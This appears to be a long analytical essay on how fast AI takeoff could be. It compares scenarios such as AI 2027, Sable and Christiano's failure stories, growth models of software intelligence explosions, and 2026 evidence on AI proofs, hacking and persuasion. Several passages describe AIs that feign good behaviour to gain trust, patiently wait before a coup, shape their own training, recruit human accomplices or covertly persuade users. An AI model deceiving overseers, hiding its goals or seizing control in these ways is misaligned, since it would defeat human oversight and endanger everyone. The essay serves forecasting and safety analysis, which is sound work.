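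The post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* models world output as the sum of what people produce and what AI produces, with AI output tripling every year. The first one-year doubling then begins when AI produces as much as people do. If human output stays flat, total output grows by about 2%, 7%, 20% and 50% in the four years before that, and then by 100%. Over those four years it grows by a factor of 1.98, just short of the doubling Christiano's test requires, though ordinary growth in human output would be enough to pass it. People living through this "slow" takeoff would see one year of clearly unusual growth, perhaps two, before the year in which the economy doubled.

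Christiano said the best objection he knew was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees, which Yudkowsky had also used. If a slightly worse AGI were like a chimpanzee, it would be nearly useless, and the jump to AGI would come as a shock. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for ability at science, whereas developers work to make AI useful at every stage. As he expected, weaker systems have come into wide use before AGI, although world output is nowhere near doubling in four years.

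Christiano's test doesn't measure when people lose control, which might happen well before output takes off. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, their last chance to keep control passes in December 2027, a year before the robot factories reach a million machines a month. World output would hardly have had time to double over four years by then, so the scenario would probably count as fast on the test, even though it would be moderate under Bostrom's classes.

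### Losing control without noticing

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how things might go wrong through two problems that make each other worse. The account includes no launch and no dates.

The first is that trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure. It is easier to reduce reported crimes than actual crimes, and easier to persuade someone than to help them find out what is true. AI would widen the gap between easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure goals by trying enormous numbers of strategies. In this scenario, which Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", companies would make profits increasingly through manipulation, and police forces would make people feel safe by hiding their failures. People would correct the worst cases for a while, until the system became too complicated to fix.

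The second problem comes from AI training, which keeps whatever scores well. A system that wants influence has a good reason to score well, because good behaviour earns it more responsibility. Tests for good behaviour may then reward only systems that are good at appearing to behave. Such systems would be useful and harmless for years. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster might set off one failure after another, at a time when society relied on AI too heavily to recover. This is "going out with a bang", though it could also happen quietly, for example if a general gave an order one day and nothing happened.

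On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano explained why people couldn't simply reverse course after handing their work to something like 100 billion AI workers. They would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workers together would be powerful enough to stop them. In his phrase, almost everyone who does anything in the world would be against going back.

This account needs no secret project, sudden leap or single villain, so it depends on fewer assumptions than the other stories. But that also makes it hard to test. Christiano accepts that the early stages would resemble ordinary corporate lobbying, that people really would be getting richer, and that experts could reasonably disagree about whether anything was wrong. It would therefore be hard to prove whether the whimper had already started.

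### Where the stories part

The table starts each clock at the event that sets the story in motion, which for *AI 2027* is the arrival of Agent-4.

| Story | Start | First week | First year | Who holds power | Turning point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race | September 2027 | A year's worth of algorithmic progress | Agent-5 advises governments and runs new factories | The AIs, behind human leaders | The committee votes to continue |
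| *AI 2027*, slowdown | September 2027 | The same | OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 and reaches superintelligence after seven months | A small committee | The committee votes to stop and reassess |
| Sable | A 16-hour overnight run | Corporate customers start to use it | It gathers money and helpers, then causes a pandemic | Sable, at first in secret | Sable influences its next round of training |
| Omega Team | Friday, 9 a.m. | A million dollars a day and a first film | A media empire with news channels | The team, for as long as Prometheus stays confined | The team begins to use its channels for persuasion, after about two years |
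| Christiano's 2019 account | No single start | No dates | No dates | People, then gradually AI systems | Society can no longer recover from a widespread AI failure |

A faster AI doesn't necessarily produce a worse ending. Prometheus redesigns itself within an hour and humanity survives, while Sable takes three years to do the same and everyone dies. The outcomes differ because of the AI's goals, its owners' goals and whether the owners can keep it confined.

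An AI's goals also explain some of the delays. Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup in December 2027, but people might still manage to switch it off, and it cares far more about succeeding than about taking over a few years sooner. Its successor waits for the same reason. Helpful behavior in the first year would therefore be weak evidence that an AI was safe, because a patient hostile AI would be helpful too.

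Other differences are about speed, and the most important is how long an AI takes to work out how its own mind functions. Agent-4 and Sable both have to do this because they want to build a more capable successor that shares their goals. Agent-4 takes about two months, using 300,000 copies of itself and OpenBrain's data centres. Sable has far fewer chips of its own and takes three years. Nobody knows how hard the problem is, so we can't say which figure is more realistic.

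The speed of takeoff also determines where a failure happens and who sees it. Christiano thought that with a fast enough takeoff, his two problems would play out inside one laboratory instead of across the world, where only a few people could notice them. In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a later start could help, for instance if governments used the time to make laboratories screen the DNA they synthesise. But they think more time helps only if people use it to change course. OpenBrain's two committees, for example, have the same few weeks and the same evidence, but one still votes to carry on.

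## What could it get done in the first days using only computers?

In most of these stories, the AI spends its first days on work that needs only computers, and the factories come later. Prometheus earns money and makes a film, Sable works on mathematics, and Gwern's AI robs people online. How much a real superintelligence could do in those days would depend on how many chips its owner already had, since nobody can build a chip factory in a week, and on how much of each job is thinking.

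### Copies and speed

A set of chips can do only so much computation per hour, so its owner has to choose between running many copies of a model at ordinary speed and running fewer copies faster, which produces less in total. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) advertises a fast mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price per word. At full speed, a budget that would keep 1,000 ordinary copies running all day would cover only 200 fast ones, which together would write half as much.

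Genewein and colleagues estimate that efficiency is tripling each year. At that rate, the same chips could run only about 2% more copies of the AI after the first week. The number could grow faster if the AI quickly found ways to improve its own software.

Suppose each copy thinks 50 times as fast as a person, like Agent-4 in *AI 2027*. In Vinge's 100 hours, it would do 5,000 hours of thinking, or about seven months' worth. In a week, it would do nearly a year's worth. It also wouldn't sleep or take weekends off, whereas a person with a full-time job works roughly 2,000 hours a year. Measured in working time, the 100 hours would equal two and a half years, and the week more than four.

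A thousand copies would do a thousand times as much thinking in total, which helps if the work divides into pieces. Extra copies don't help much when each step depends on the one before, because the longest single line of thought that fits into 100 hours is still seven months, however many copies there are.

### The part of a job that has to wait

Few jobs consist of thought alone. Programs take time to run, and people take time to answer messages. If a fraction w of a job goes on waiting, and the AI does the rest s times faster than a person, then the whole job speeds up by:

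**speedup = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)**

Time spent waiting for the outside world limits how much faster thinking can speed up a job, which programmers know as Amdahl's law. Suppose a job would take a person 100 days, including ten days of waiting. An AI working at 50 times human speed would cut the other 90 days to 1.8, but it would still have to wait the full ten. It would finish in 11.8 days, only about 8.5 times faster than the person. At 500 times human speed, it would still need 10.2 days.

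| Share of the job spent waiting | Speedup if the AI thinks 50 times faster | Time for a job that takes a person a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 7 days |
| 1% | 34 | 11 days |
| 10% | 8.5 | 43 days |
| 50% | 2 | 6 months |

The Omega Team runs into this limit when its customers take eight hours to pay, and Prometheus can't think its way around that.

While it waits, the AI can start other jobs, so its total output may barely fall. Sometimes it can also replace a slow experiment with a simulation, or guess the answer and carry on. But doing other jobs doesn't make a plan with a deadline finish sooner. Gwern's AI has to finish before people shut down the internet, so its slowest unavoidable sequence of steps has to fit within that time.

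### What AI did in days in 2026

There is now some evidence about what AI can do in this sort of time, from models well short of superintelligence.

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way of proving that a message came from its supposed sender. It was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that effectively halves the length of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, the expected work to recover a key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. Larger keys are still impractical to attack. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

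Several copies of the model worked together on HAWK, with access to published research. One dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work. The researcher in charge was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly helped with project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on the blog Cryptography Engineering, points out that the attack extends well-known tools that human experts had not combined in this way, and contains no fundamentally new mathematics.

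The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture had been open since 2008. It implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) set its research system to work on the conjecture, using copies of an unreleased Anthropic model. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the system completed a proof on the third day of the run. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it.

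It's harder to say how much PSI's people contributed. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Scott Aaronson, who co-wrote the conjecture, names two people who led the effort but says he doesn't know how much PSI's system contributed compared with the model inside it. He was surprised that a large batch of proofs from OpenAI a few weeks earlier hadn't included this one, since he assumed the company had tried. If it had, another leading system had failed on the same problem. We seldom hear about failed attempts, since companies announce the three-day runs that work.

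There are better records of how much time and human help AI needed to check old mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem has had a proof since 1995, but mathematicians expected to need years to rewrite it in a form that a computer could check. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that dozens of copies of Claude did it in 11 days, producing 13 million lines of Lean code. They generated about six billion tokens, the chunks of text that language models read and write. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* puts the cost at $300,000, based on the list price of a comparable model. The man in the headline is Kevin Buzzard, who has a five-year grant of £1 million for a similar project. He thinks the result adds nothing to mathematics but shows that computers will soon be able to check new research as it appears.

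Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* is a day-by-day account of a run by AI agents. It reports that people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but wrote none of the mathematics beyond a one-line statement of the goal. On the morning of the fifth day, the agents' shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of one major step, but the agents finished it that evening.

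The agents did need help staying organised. In earlier attempts, they lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The successful attempt used a platform that showed every agent which statements still needed proofs. One of the researchers designed it with his university collaborators.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) reports that in November, 1,000 agents repeated the job in 28.7 hours without a researcher steering them. That is about nine times faster, but the extra copies were not the only reason, since the agents also ran a newer model and started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 smaller results from the first run. Extra copies also caused problems. When the researchers tried to run 100 agents on one shared machine, more than half the runs failed or had to restart because the machine ran out of memory, storage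 or processing power.

The repeat run also gives a rough idea of how fast current agents think. They wrote about two billion tokens, or nearly 1,200 a minute each. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, that's around 870 words a minute, a little over four times the 200 words a minute assumed for a person in the Sable calculation. Words are a poor measure of thought, and the average includes time the agents spent waiting for their computers. Still, 50 times human speed is much faster than this.

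The largest of these projects needed the most people. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of a class of mathematical symmetries, and its original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Engineers and mathematicians at a startup directed dozens of agents to turn it into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). The agents started with a blueprint of the proof, and *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, credits about 30 people. Besides translating the proof, the team had to resolve 34 noteworthy problems in the published arguments, and the work produced a new result in group theory.

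By late November the pace of results had become hard to follow. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) describes still trying to take in AI proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and of a major conjecture about the limits of computation when another result arrived during a meal. Sable also proves the Riemann hypothesis, though it keeps the proof to itself, so at least the mathematics in that story is no longer fictional.

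### Why a quick check matters

A computer can check whether the HAWK attack and the Lean proofs work. Anyone can run the attack on a weakened version of HAWK and see whether it recovers the key, and Lean rejects a proof with a gap in it. An AI can therefore try an idea, find out that it's wrong and try another without waiting for a person.

Anthropic's researchers also gave Mythos Preview a target that lacked such a check, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which protects much of the world's data by scrambling it in ten rounds. Cryptographers study weaker versions with fewer rounds, and the researchers asked the model to improve on the best known attack against the seven-round version. At first it responded that there was nothing to find. After a few messages telling it to aim higher, it found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, again at a cost of about $100,000.

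Anthropic says the model found the attack in a week, and that two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves it was correct. The attack is still far too slow to run, so they had to check the argument instead. A model 50 times faster would have found the attack in under four hours, but the project would still have taken nearly a month.

The researchers weren't cryptographers, and experts would presumably have been quicker. A superintelligence pursuing its own plans also wouldn't need to convince two people at Anthropic. It would still need to check whether it was right, and the more its next step depended on the answer, the longer it would have to spend checking.

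Even a proof that Lean has accepted may have to wait for human reviewers. The Next Web reports that Lean's main mathematical library doesn't accept AI reviews of new material, and that its volunteers have about 3,000 submissions open. The Fermat proof can't go in as it stands. That would hardly matter to an AI that wanted the theorem for its own use, but it would slow down one that needed other people to rely on its work.

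### Breaking into computers

Hacking is much more like the HAWK problem than the AES one. An attempt to break into a program usually works or fails within moments, and an attacker can practise on a private copy of the software. One would therefore expect AI to improve at hacking quickly, and it has. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview could, on its own, find and exploit flaws in almost every piece of software its researchers tried. Genewein and colleagues list an OpenAI project in which AI found, confirmed and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand flaws in the core of Linux, the operating system on which most servers run. An attacker would already need limited access to a computer to use those flaws to gain more control over it.

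None of this comes close to the billion devices that Gwern's AI seizes in a weekend. After finding a flaw in a test copy of a program, the AI would still have to reach the real machines, run something useful on them and avoid notice. Their owners might be watching and could change their defences at any time. The AI can practise the break-in on the test copy, but it can't rehearse how the owners will react.

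Speed would help it most in exploiting software flaws before people could fix them. According to Anthropic, AI already finds so many flaws that the people who sort, confirm and repair them are struggling to keep up. An AI that found thousands in its first day could use them before they were repaired. No one knows how many machines it could take over that way, but this is one of the few areas where hours of superhuman work might matter before anyone could respond.

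### Persuading people

Bostrom's AI needs at least one human accomplice, and the Omega Team changes the politics of whole countries. Recent experiments have produced very different evidence about how easy it would be to recruit an accomplice or change a country's politics.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in nearly 19,000 conversations. In the main tests, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Champion debaters, who had researched the issues and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000, moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did. AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test with real money, AI was more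 than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to charity.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from quickly writing long replies with a lot of facts. Its replies averaged 294 words and started almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to short messages at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Writing even faster wouldn't help an AI much more, because people can read only so quickly.

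A scheming AI would probably want to be less obvious. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a chatbot that secretly argued against people's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their views had shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, about as much as campaign advertisements change a candidate's popularity, and the margin of error reached zero. The effect showed no clear sign of growing over time. A single open conversation moved attitudes about ten times as much.

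An AI can persuade people through argument when it has their full attention, but hints scattered through ordinary conversations do very little. This makes it hard for an AI to win over a country both secretly and quickly. At this rate, it would have made almost no progress after two months.

The experiments are less informative about Bostrom's accomplice, because they measured average changes in people's opinions and his scenario requires only one unusually willing person. An AI with thousands of copies could hold thousands of conversations at once and drop the unpromising ones. But agreeing slightly more with a policy is very different from helping a machine escape, and no one in either experiment was asked to do anything dangerous or illegal. A superintelligence might, however, be much better at persuasion than the models of 2026.

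Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for these persuasive powers outside the laboratory. He reasoned that their effects should be visible by now, since every political campaign and intelligence agency can use an AI that beats champion debaters, but he found no evidence of them. He takes this as a warning about other "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear measure of success, because persuasion is one of the few for which researchers can compare test scores with real-world effects.

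### Jobs without a quick check

Much of what the AIs in the stories do in their first weeks is fuzzy in this sense. They guess how a government will respond to a crisis, decide which employee to trust, or hide their abilities from people who may already be suspicious. A superintelligence would by definition be better than people at all of these, but it would often have to wait to learn whether it had judged correctly.

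Copies could check one another's work. In the Fermat run, agents usually examined a statement before any of them tried to prove it, and they caught several false ones early. This works well for mistakes in reasoning, but less well when every copy lacks the same fact, such as whether a particular official will panic, because they can all agree on the wrong answer.

Earning money online falls in between. A program that sells a service finds out within hours whether customers will pay, and it can start with small sums to keep mistakes cheap. Seizing power is at the far end, because the AI can't practice on a copy of the world and people may switch it off if a first attempt fails. A week at 50 times human speed would give it nearly a year to plan, but much of what it needed to know would depend on decisions people hadn't yet made.

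## How much could AI improve in the first year?

The AI in those calculations does not become more capable during the week. That is hard to believe over a year, because an AI able to do everything its makers do could also work on better AI. Forecasters often study this case with the number of chips held fixed, so that all the improvement comes from better algorithms and data. If progress then keeps speeding up, they call it a software intelligence explosion. Growth models put Good's verbal argument for an explosion into equations, and whether one occurs in them depends on a few numbers that nobody has measured well.

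### Solomonoff's infinity point

Ray Solomonoff made an early attempt to answer this question in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). The cost of computing was then halving about every four years, and he assumed the pace depended on how many computer scientists were working on it. If artificial researchers doubled their number, costs would halve every two years instead. The same money would then buy more artificial researchers, who would make computers cheaper still.

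Let c be the size of the research community compared with the human one, x the computing power a dollar buys, and R the yearly spending on artificial researchers. Solomonoff's two equations are:

**dc/dt = R·x**

**d(ln x)/dt = 0.173·c**

In the first equation, the community grows by the amount the money can buy. In the second, computing power per dollar grows at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community. The constant 0.173 makes computing power per dollar double every four years when only humans are at work.

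Together, the equations imply that c becomes infinite after a finite time. With R = 1, which is enough to buy a second research community each year at the starting prices, this takes 4.6 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.5, so cutting the budget a hundredfold increases the time less than fivefold.

Infinitely many doublings can fit into a limited time if each takes half as long as the last. If the first takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, the total never exceeds four years.

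Solomonoff guessed that by about 2025, the equivalent of 10,000 human brains would cost $100 million. Spending $10 million a year from then on would lead to the infinity point in 11 years. He didn't take the infinity literally, because in science it usually means that the equations have stopped being valid. He also noted that computing had kept getting cheaper only because engineers kept finding radically new technologies, such as the transistor. But he thought the research community could well grow a hundredfold in those 11 years.

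### The growth equation

Solomonoff assumed that twice as many researchers always make progress twice as fast. Economists usually drop that assumption, using an equation associated with the growth theorist Charles Jones:

**dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)**

For AI research, A is the efficiency of the algorithms, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that sets the units.

The exponent λ, normally between 0 and 1, measures how well researchers work in parallel. At λ = 1, doubling the staff doubles the speed of progress. At λ = 0.5, doubling the staff raises the speed by only 41%, because people duplicate work or wait for one another.

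The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become as the easy ones run out. At β = 0, a team of constant size achieves the same percentage gain every year. At β = 0.5, its percentage gains have halved by the time the algorithms are four times as efficient.

While humans do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, L depends on A. On a fixed stock of chips, C, algorithms that are twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = C·A. Putting that into the equation gives:

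**dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)**

This has the form dA/dt = k·A^p, where the growth exponent is p = 1 + λ − β. Each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before, so doublings get shorter if λ is larger than β, which puts p above 1, and longer if β is larger.

Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month.

| Growth exponent | Each doubling, compared with the last | Gain after 6 months | Gain after 12 months |
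|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.8 | 15% longer | 24-fold | 167-fold |
| p = 1 | The same | 64-fold | 4,096-fold |
| p = 1.2 | 13% shorter | About 1,800-fold | Infinite before the eighth month ends |

With p = 0.8, progress slows down all year, yet the algorithms still double more than seven times. Yudkowsky's view that self-improvement must either flatline or go FOOM is roughly right if the process can run for ever, but even a slowing process can change a great deal within a single year.

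The length of the first doubling matters as much as the exponent, because it stretches or shrinks the whole curve. If the first doubling takes a year instead of a month, the p = 1.2 curve reaches infinity after almost eight years.

Bostrom's illustrative equation approaches p = 2 once the AI does most of the work. Jones's equation gives p = 2 only if λ is 1, meaning extra researchers never get in one another's way, and β is 0, meaning ideas never become harder to find.

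No real system can follow a curve with p above 1 all the way to infinity, because every task needs some minimum amount of computation. No algorithm will make a pocket calculator do the work of a top scientist. In the example with p = 1.2, algorithms become a million times as efficient in a little over seven months and a billion times as efficient 11 days later, and the next doubling takes less than half a day. β therefore has to rise at some point before the curve reaches infinity.

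The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), gives world population as a famous example of a curve of this kind that did not continue. Population grew so fast for much of the twentieth century that a model published in 1960 projected it would become infinite by 2026. Near the end of 2026, it is a little over eight billion.

### Forethought's estimate

Forecasting a real first year requires knowing the speed of progress on the first day, the balance between λ and β, and the distance to the ceiling. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated all three in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

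Their clock starts when an AI company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. That multiplies research labour by 900. The company gets no more chips, and nobody pauses the work to understand it or check that it is safe. Davidson and Houlden then ran many simulations, drawing the inputs at random from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
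|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speedup of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Gain in speed from extra parallel labour (an exponent) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The initial speedup is much smaller than 900 because experiments still need chips. When interviewers asked five AI researchers directly, their answers implied that software progress would be about 10 times faster. Asking about each source of speedup separately implied 28 times faster. A simple economic model gave 15 times, and Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8 to be cautious.

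Forethought's papers use a ratio, r, instead of the growth equation's exponent, p. In the simplest version, r = λ/β, and r is above 1 exactly when p is. Davidson and Houlden multiply λ by another factor, α, to account for the role of thinking, as opposed to experiments, in research. Their median values are λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, which give r = 1.2 and p = 1.05, so each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the last.

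Davidson and Houlden reached their estimate of 1.2 through a long series of judgements. The ratio is the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles, and it can be estimated from past data. The best data, from programs that recognise images, give 1.4. Davidson and Houlden doubled this because better algorithms also make an AI more capable, then raised it to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training. They cut it to 3 because the supply of chips for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because past researchers kept getting bigger machines that made new discoveries possible. Finally, they subtracted 0.5 for the easy ideas that people will have used up by 2030. Without the initial doubling, the same steps would have given a ratio below 1.

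Their estimate of the ceiling is even more speculative. They estimate that AI training is 100 to a million times less efficient than a human lifetime of learning, and that human learning is at least 10,000 times less efficient than the best possible. People take in very little data for the size of their brains, for instance, and spend much of their time learning things irrelevant to AI research. In the simulations, r falls steadily to zero as software approaches the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way there, and progress slows from then on.

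Davidson and Houlden estimate a probability of about 60% that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about 20% that more than ten years' worth would. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent story, and the first ChatGPT. Because they attribute half of recent progress to chips, software would have to improve by six years' worth at its usual rate to produce three years of total progress.

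The feedback loop contributes less to that headline estimate than one might expect. To fit six years of software progress into one, research only has to become six times faster and stay at that speed. About 60% of the initial speedups that Davidson and Houlden sampled would be at least that large, and 17% would reach the factor of 20 needed for ten years of total progress. Their simulations, which include the feedback loop, gave similar figures of 57% and 18% before rounding, because the runs that accelerate and the runs that slow down nearly cancel out over a full year.

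The loop makes a bigger difference over shorter periods. The simulations gave a 41% chance of three years' progress within four months, about twice the chance with the initial speedup alone. They gave a 12% chance of ten years' progress in four months, which no initial speedup in the range could produce without further acceleration. So the one-year forecast depends mostly on how much 900 times the labour would speed up progress on the first day, and estimates of that so far rest on a few researchers' guesses and simple arithmetic.

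Davidson and Houlden also tried a version in which AI takes over research gradually, with more generous inputs for the earlier start. The chance of ten years' progress in one year rose to 32%, while the chance of three years' progress hardly changed. They don't put much faith in the exact numbers. They think progress averaged over a year could easily be three times faster than now and might be ten times faster, but that thirty times faster would require a major change in how AI works.

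### Can thinking replace chips?

Forethought assumes in its model that labour can make up for missing chips to a moderate degree. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how readily a company swaps one input for another when their relative prices change.

Suppose labour and chips start out equally important, and labour then grows 900-fold while chips stay the same. With σ = 2, effective research effort grows 240-fold. With σ = 1 it grows 30-fold, and with σ = 0.5 it doesn't quite double. When σ is below 1, the fixed supply of chips caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Software progress could then accelerate for ever only if ideas became easier to find as algorithms improved, which few people expect.

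In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ from the behaviour of the AI companies OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They collected data on staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and computing use between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They then looked at how research computation per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of computation.

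Counting plain computation gave a σ of 2.58, so chips and people looked like good substitutes. Counting experiments close to the size of the largest current models gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra thinking is worthless without extra experiments.

Both answers come from the same history. Computation became far cheaper relative to wages, and companies used much more of it per employee, as if they were replacing people with chips. But the largest models also grew, so the price of an experiment near the frontier rose faster than wages. Companies kept paying for these experiments, as if they could not use people instead.

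There is good reason to doubt both numbers. If plain computation were the right measure, adding the size of the largest models to the calculation should have left σ unchanged, but σ fell sharply. In one of Whitfill and Wu's own checks, a different way of calculating chip prices also reduced the 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the threshold of 1. For the frontier estimate, they took one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024 and applied that fraction to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

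The disagreement is about whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. If a technique that works on a tiny model also works on a huge one, a company with a fixed number of chips can test thousands of ideas on small models, and smarter researchers will choose better ideas to test. If researchers can trust only results from models near the size of the frontier ones, the number of tests stays fixed. More efficient algorithms wouldn't raise that number, because they improve the experiments and the frontier models in the same proportion. An AI much better than people at predicting large results from small ones could loosen this limit, but Whitfill and Wu's data come from human researchers, so we can't tell from them whether it would.

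Economist Benjamin Jones (2025) includes the bottleneck in a more general model, in which AI's effect on any research field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow the field's progress.

### Too many researchers at once

Even with plenty of chips, enough AI researchers might run out of useful work to do in parallel. The growth equation uses λ to account for this, but treats it as a constant. With λ = 0.5, every doubling of the workforce speeds up progress by 41%, whether the workforce grows from ten to twenty or from a billion to two billion.

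In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, thinks that is implausible. He points out that no number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them in several rounds. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, would let more engineers work in parallel. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology" and treats them as a separate input that takes research to improve.

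In his model, an intelligence explosion can go at full speed only if this technology keeps up with the growth in the number of researchers. If it lags behind that growth but still improves faster than technology as a whole, the explosion is slower. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it.

Nobody has measured which case applies to AI research. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and seeing when extra agents stop helping. The proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem are some evidence that this limit can rise. Dozens of agents needed a special platform to work together in one run, and a few months later a thousand agents worked together. But those agents had a proof checker to settle disagreements,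 while AI researchers often have to wait for the results of an experiment.

Copies of one model also tend to share its blind spots. Trammell writes that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human teams, though today's AI teams are much less varied.

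### Better judgement and better chips

Forethought converts every improvement into an equivalent number of extra copies. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) focuses more on "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from results. This skill could matter more than the number of copies when chips are scarce, because a researcher with better taste gets more out of each experiment.

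The model has three stages. The first estimates when AI will be able to replace a company's whole coding staff, based mainly on the lengths of the programming tasks that successive AIs can complete. The second follows AI until its research taste matches the best human researcher's, at which point it can do all of the company's AI research. In the third, AI improves itself until it nears the limits of intelligence. The model multiplies taste by the number of experiments to get the research effort, which goes into an equation like Jones's.

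By the last stage, better coding hardly helps, because there are too few chips to run the experiments. Whether progress accelerates without more chips depends on whether research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. The AI Futures Project calls such acceleration a "taste-only singularity", and it happens in 38% of simulations with the inputs chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters. In the median case, if only taste were improving, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the one before. The calculations behind *AI 2027* were based on the assumption that each doubling would take about 30% less time.

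Unlike Forethought's model, this one lets the supply of chips keep growing, so a slowing feedback loop can still lead to superintelligence. Lifland's simulations gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow the automation of coding within a year and a 43% chance within three. His own estimates were higher, at 30% and 60%, partly because AI might also speed up chip production, which the model leaves out.

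Superintelligence here means an AI that surpasses the best humans at virtually all mental work by twice the gap between the median professional and the best. This definition compares AI with individuals, whereas Genewein and colleagues compare it with organisations of tens of thousands of people. The year in these forecasts also begins well before a superintelligence exists. By the time one arrived, AI researchers would already have found many of the easiest improvements, so its first year might bring less progress than the year before.

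In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project began simulating the training of each new model, because a better algorithm does little until somebody trains an AI with it. This change made very fast takeoffs less likely in its simulations. One of its forecasters also sees a 25% chance that unforeseen delays would stretch any takeoff to at least six months.

The model has 33 adjustable numbers, which makes it hard to see which assumptions matter. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, uses only eight. Its forecast doesn't depend on fully automated coding or superhuman research taste. If computing power and algorithms keep improving at current rates, its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032, and in most of its simulations AI becomes between a thousand and ten million times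 as efficient by 2035. That range is too wide to plan around, but even a thousandfold gain would be a large change, and the model reaches it without a sudden leap.

Chips and software can also improve each other. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research fields in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. For example, better AI might help design better chips, which would run more AI researchers. In a second loop, research raises economic output, which pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive when these loops together outweigh diminishing returns, which can happen even if no single loop is strong enough.

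In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, with software research fully automated but only 5% of the work in other fields automated, growth became infinite within six years. As with Solomonoff's infinity, the equations fail at that point, but a great deal would have to change before then. Bottlenecks didn't prevent this runaway growth as long as AI kept taking over tasks fast enough. The result supports a broad acceleration over several years much more than a huge jump in the first year.

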